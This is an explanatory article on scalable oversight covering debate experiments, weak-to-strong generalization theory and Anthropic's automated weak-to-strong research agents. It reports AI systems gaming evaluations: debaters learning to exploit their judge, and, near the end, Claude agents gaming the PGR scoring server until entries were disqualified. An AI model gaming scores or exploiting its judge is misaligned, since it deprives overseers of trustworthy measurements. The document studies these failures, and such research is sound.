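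#### When a critic improves the labels

Elasky and colleagues found in experiments that debate made the labels more accurate for three of five pairs of models. They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. For a pair of Qwen models, the gain was between 7 and 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions. The other two pairs showed no effect. Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions, which matters because rewarding a wrong solution trains the model to repeat it.

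Debate helped when the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In the two pairs without gains, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less checking after seeing the critic's claims. The optimists' argument for self-feedback doesn't explain this pattern, because the stronger model was better at verifying solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, including those where debate failed. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers.

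The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest using one answer, one independent critique and one verdict, which takes less computation. They measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them.

#### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models. Among people who read a debate and then judged the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, the final scores are a better comparison than the gains. Pooling judgements helped further, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups cast votes weighted by each person's confidence.

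Results for models were mixed. With no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this last drop could be due to chance. With planted beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Larger panels didn't reliably help either. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

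Even so, GPT-5.2 was more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate, probably because the facts were in its training data. A model that already has the answer can gain little from a debate, and one that can't assess the arguments may be misled by them. Scalable oversight is meant for a somewhat different case, in which the judge doesn't know the answer but can follow an argument about it. The results of Elasky and colleagues come closer to this case, but only for problems that a program can check.

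All these experiments used debaters that had not trained against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train debaters this way. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

#### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the models' incentive to win. Two models that disagree look for the premise or step that divides them, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges reached 62.1% accuracy this way, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But once the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends much more on the models than on the judge. If both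 models settle on the same wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason reliably and follow instructions.

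## When does a model trained by a weaker one surpass it?

Debate, critiques and task decomposition are meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, while weak-to-strong training accepts flawed judgement and relies on how the stronger model generalizes from it. Developers train the stronger model on the supervisor's labels, some of which are wrong, and hope it learns the task without the mistakes. Suppose a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow. A human reviewer's verdicts will be unreliable, but a model that can write such code may already be able to tell whether it does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to elicit that ability, not teach it. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, alignment in general works by eliciting abilities a model already has.

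### Training GPT-4 on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do the task. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

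Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Because PGR is a share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, it can make a small gain look large. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 79% also has a PGR of 0.5. Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR, so they can only measure it on tasks that someone can already supervise well.

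The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a review is positive, the median PGR was about 0.25 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 0.8 by adding a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the label. With this change, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about GPT-2's level performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but researchers still use the same setup.

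Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. It helped to train in smaller steps, where the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled examples for the next one. The worst results came from reward models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, and the smaller steps made no difference. This matters more than the chess result because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

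The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to PGR, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

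### The survey's explanation and its limits

Cao and colleagues attribute such results to the broad generalization that pretraining makes possible. For example, a model can generalize from principles to behaviour. In one project they describe, a pretrained model used 16 hand-written rules to produce its own training examples. In another, a weaker model wrote the principles that researchers used to align a stronger one.

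A model can also generalize from easy tasks to hard ones. Developers train it on problems that people can label correctly, then use it on problems that people can't. The survey cites a study in which models trained on easy examples were sometimes competitive with models trained on hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalization differs from weak-to-strong training, in which the labels cover the hard cases but some are wrong.

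This explanation mostly restates the result, since it doesn't predict when a model will generalize well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are unknown, and models sometimes generalize only a little from easy tasks to hard ones. In Qi and colleagues' logic puzzle experiments, for example, training on correct answers to small puzzles helped the 12-billion-parameter model only slightly with large ones.

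Weak-to-strong generalization can also fail when the supervisor is unfamiliar with the material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label images corrupted in 19 ways. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. Human experts could have a similar problem. A radiologist may misread scans from an unfamiliar machine, and people supervising a superhuman model would often face work that is new to them as well as difficult.

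Another limit, which Cao and colleagues point out, is that most of these methods need a weak model that is already sufficiently aligned. Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors on correct labels, so the supervisors learned the right task and made errors only through lack of ability. If a supervisor consistently favoured flattering answers over correct ones, a capable student might learn to flatter very well.

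### Errors the student can't copy

Under the main theoretical account, a student improves on its supervisor when it can't reproduce the supervisor's errors. Suppose house prices rise with floor area along a straight line, and the student can only learn straight lines. The supervisor's estimates zigzag around the true line and also tilt away from it. Training finds the straight line closest to those estimates. That line can't follow the zigzags, so they average out, but it copies the tilt.

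Let f be the correct answers and f + e₁ + e₂ the supervisor's labels, where e₁ is the part of the error that the student can represent (the tilt) and e₂ is the part it can't (the zigzag). By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's mean squared error is ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The student learns f + e₁, so its error is ‖e₁‖². One supervisor can therefore be a much better teacher than another that is equally accurate. Suppose supervisors A and B both have an error of 5. If ‖e₁‖² is 1 for A and 4 for B, A's student has an error of 1 and B's student has an error of 4.

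*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a more general version of this. It defines misfit as the mean squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels, and shows that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. In the example, the misfit is 4 for A's student and 1 for B's. The result is attractive in practice because developers can measure misfit without correct labels.

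The example assumes squared error and a linear student that finds the best fit to the labels, which roughly describes retraining only the last layer of a network. The example also assumes that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what happens when it can't. If prices don't quite follow a straight line, and even the best line has an error of 2, the students' errors rise to 3 and 6. B's student is now worse than B, whose error is 5. Misfit is also harder to interpret, because a student can differ from its supervisor by missing part of the truth as well as by avoiding the supervisor's mistakes.

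Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer require that the student can represent the truth, but their guarantee has an extra error term:

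student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

These are averages over possible training runs. The student is certain to improve only if ε is smaller than the misfit, and in one worked example ε approaches zero as the student gets larger. Their analysis also suggests that students do better when they make confident predictions, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss.

This theory may still apply to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 could surely represent the mistakes of a much smaller model, because a student may fail to copy errors if it sees too few examples of them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and student of equal capacity. Both were linear models with p parameters, trained by the same rule until each fitted its data exactly. The student was trained on m examples labelled by the teacher.

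If m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly and gains nothing. With fewer examples, it recovers only part of what the teacher learned, and it tends to keep the patterns along which the inputs vary most. Those patterns matter most for its predictions, so it can lose more of the teacher's noise than of the teacher's knowledge. With too few examples, it may lose too much of the knowledge. A student can therefore beat its teacher without a structural advantage, but only with a suitable number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from a teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

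The theory also helps explain why human supervisors might be worse teachers than small models. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, since they learn from so much human text. Human mistakes could then be mostly the kind that a student can copy. Burns and colleagues add that GPT-4's ability may have been unusually easy to elicit because its pretraining data contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas there would be no such examples for superhuman abilities.

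### Why some correct labels are still needed

Developers with several weak supervisors, such as different models or human experts, have to decide how much to trust each one. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as the example of supervisors A and B shows. Li and Cai proved that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to make that decision.

Their proof constructs two situations that look identical to the developer. Both have the same inputs and the same answers from two supervisors, X and Y, but the truth differs. In the first, a student trained on X's labels does worse than X, with an error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. In the second, the student does better than X, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25. The results for Y are reversed. The best mixture gives X a weight of 5/8 in the first situation and 3/8 in the second, but the developer can't tell from the available data which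 situation applies. The situations can look identical because a label is the truth plus an error, so an opposite change in the errors can cancel a change in the truth and leave every label the same.

A modest number of correct labels can resolve this. In Li and Cai's model, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to k/n, where n is the number of correct labels and k is smaller than the number of supervisors. With ten supervisors, k is at most 9, however large the student is. Doubling the number of correct labels halves the limit. The labels must also cover the cases that matter, since a random sample may miss rare ones. These results apply to squared error and linear learners, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

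In practice, unlabelled data may often be enough to pick out a good supervisor. Jeon and colleagues first trained the student on examples where all the supervisors agreed, then adjusted each supervisor's weight as training continued. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight. But comparing supervisors can't reveal a mistake that they all share.

### Claude agents search for better methods

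In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had copies of the company's model Claude look for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

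Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a vague direction, such as changing the weight of different training examples, and the agents shared results and code. They reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

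Several of their methods try to remove the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns them. One estimates how likely each label is to be right, using the supervisor's confidence and the pretrained student's predictions, and trains the student on the corrected labels. This method reached a PGR of 0.78. Another keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar examples, and it reached 0.75.

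The researchers then tried two of the methods on new tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's own judgments of the replies poorly, and they tested only this method.

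The 0.97 also depended on correct labels. The student never trained on them, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used them to calculate PGR. The experiment shows that very good methods exist for this pair of models and this dataset, but not that agents could find such methods for a task where nobody has the correct labels. The transfer to mathematics is encouraging, but the results on code and Sonnet 4 suggest that a method found on one task can't be assumed to work on another. The agents also gamed the scoring in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

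Cao and colleagues end their survey with the hope that models will eventually do alignment research themselves and people will evaluate proposals instead of producing them. Anthropic's agents did such research on one problem. The researchers had chosen that problem because a single number measures success on it, which is not true of most alignment problems.

A follow-up in August 2026 measured how models behave, which is closer to the usual sense of alignment than how accurately they label. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public benchmarks. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the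 gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark.
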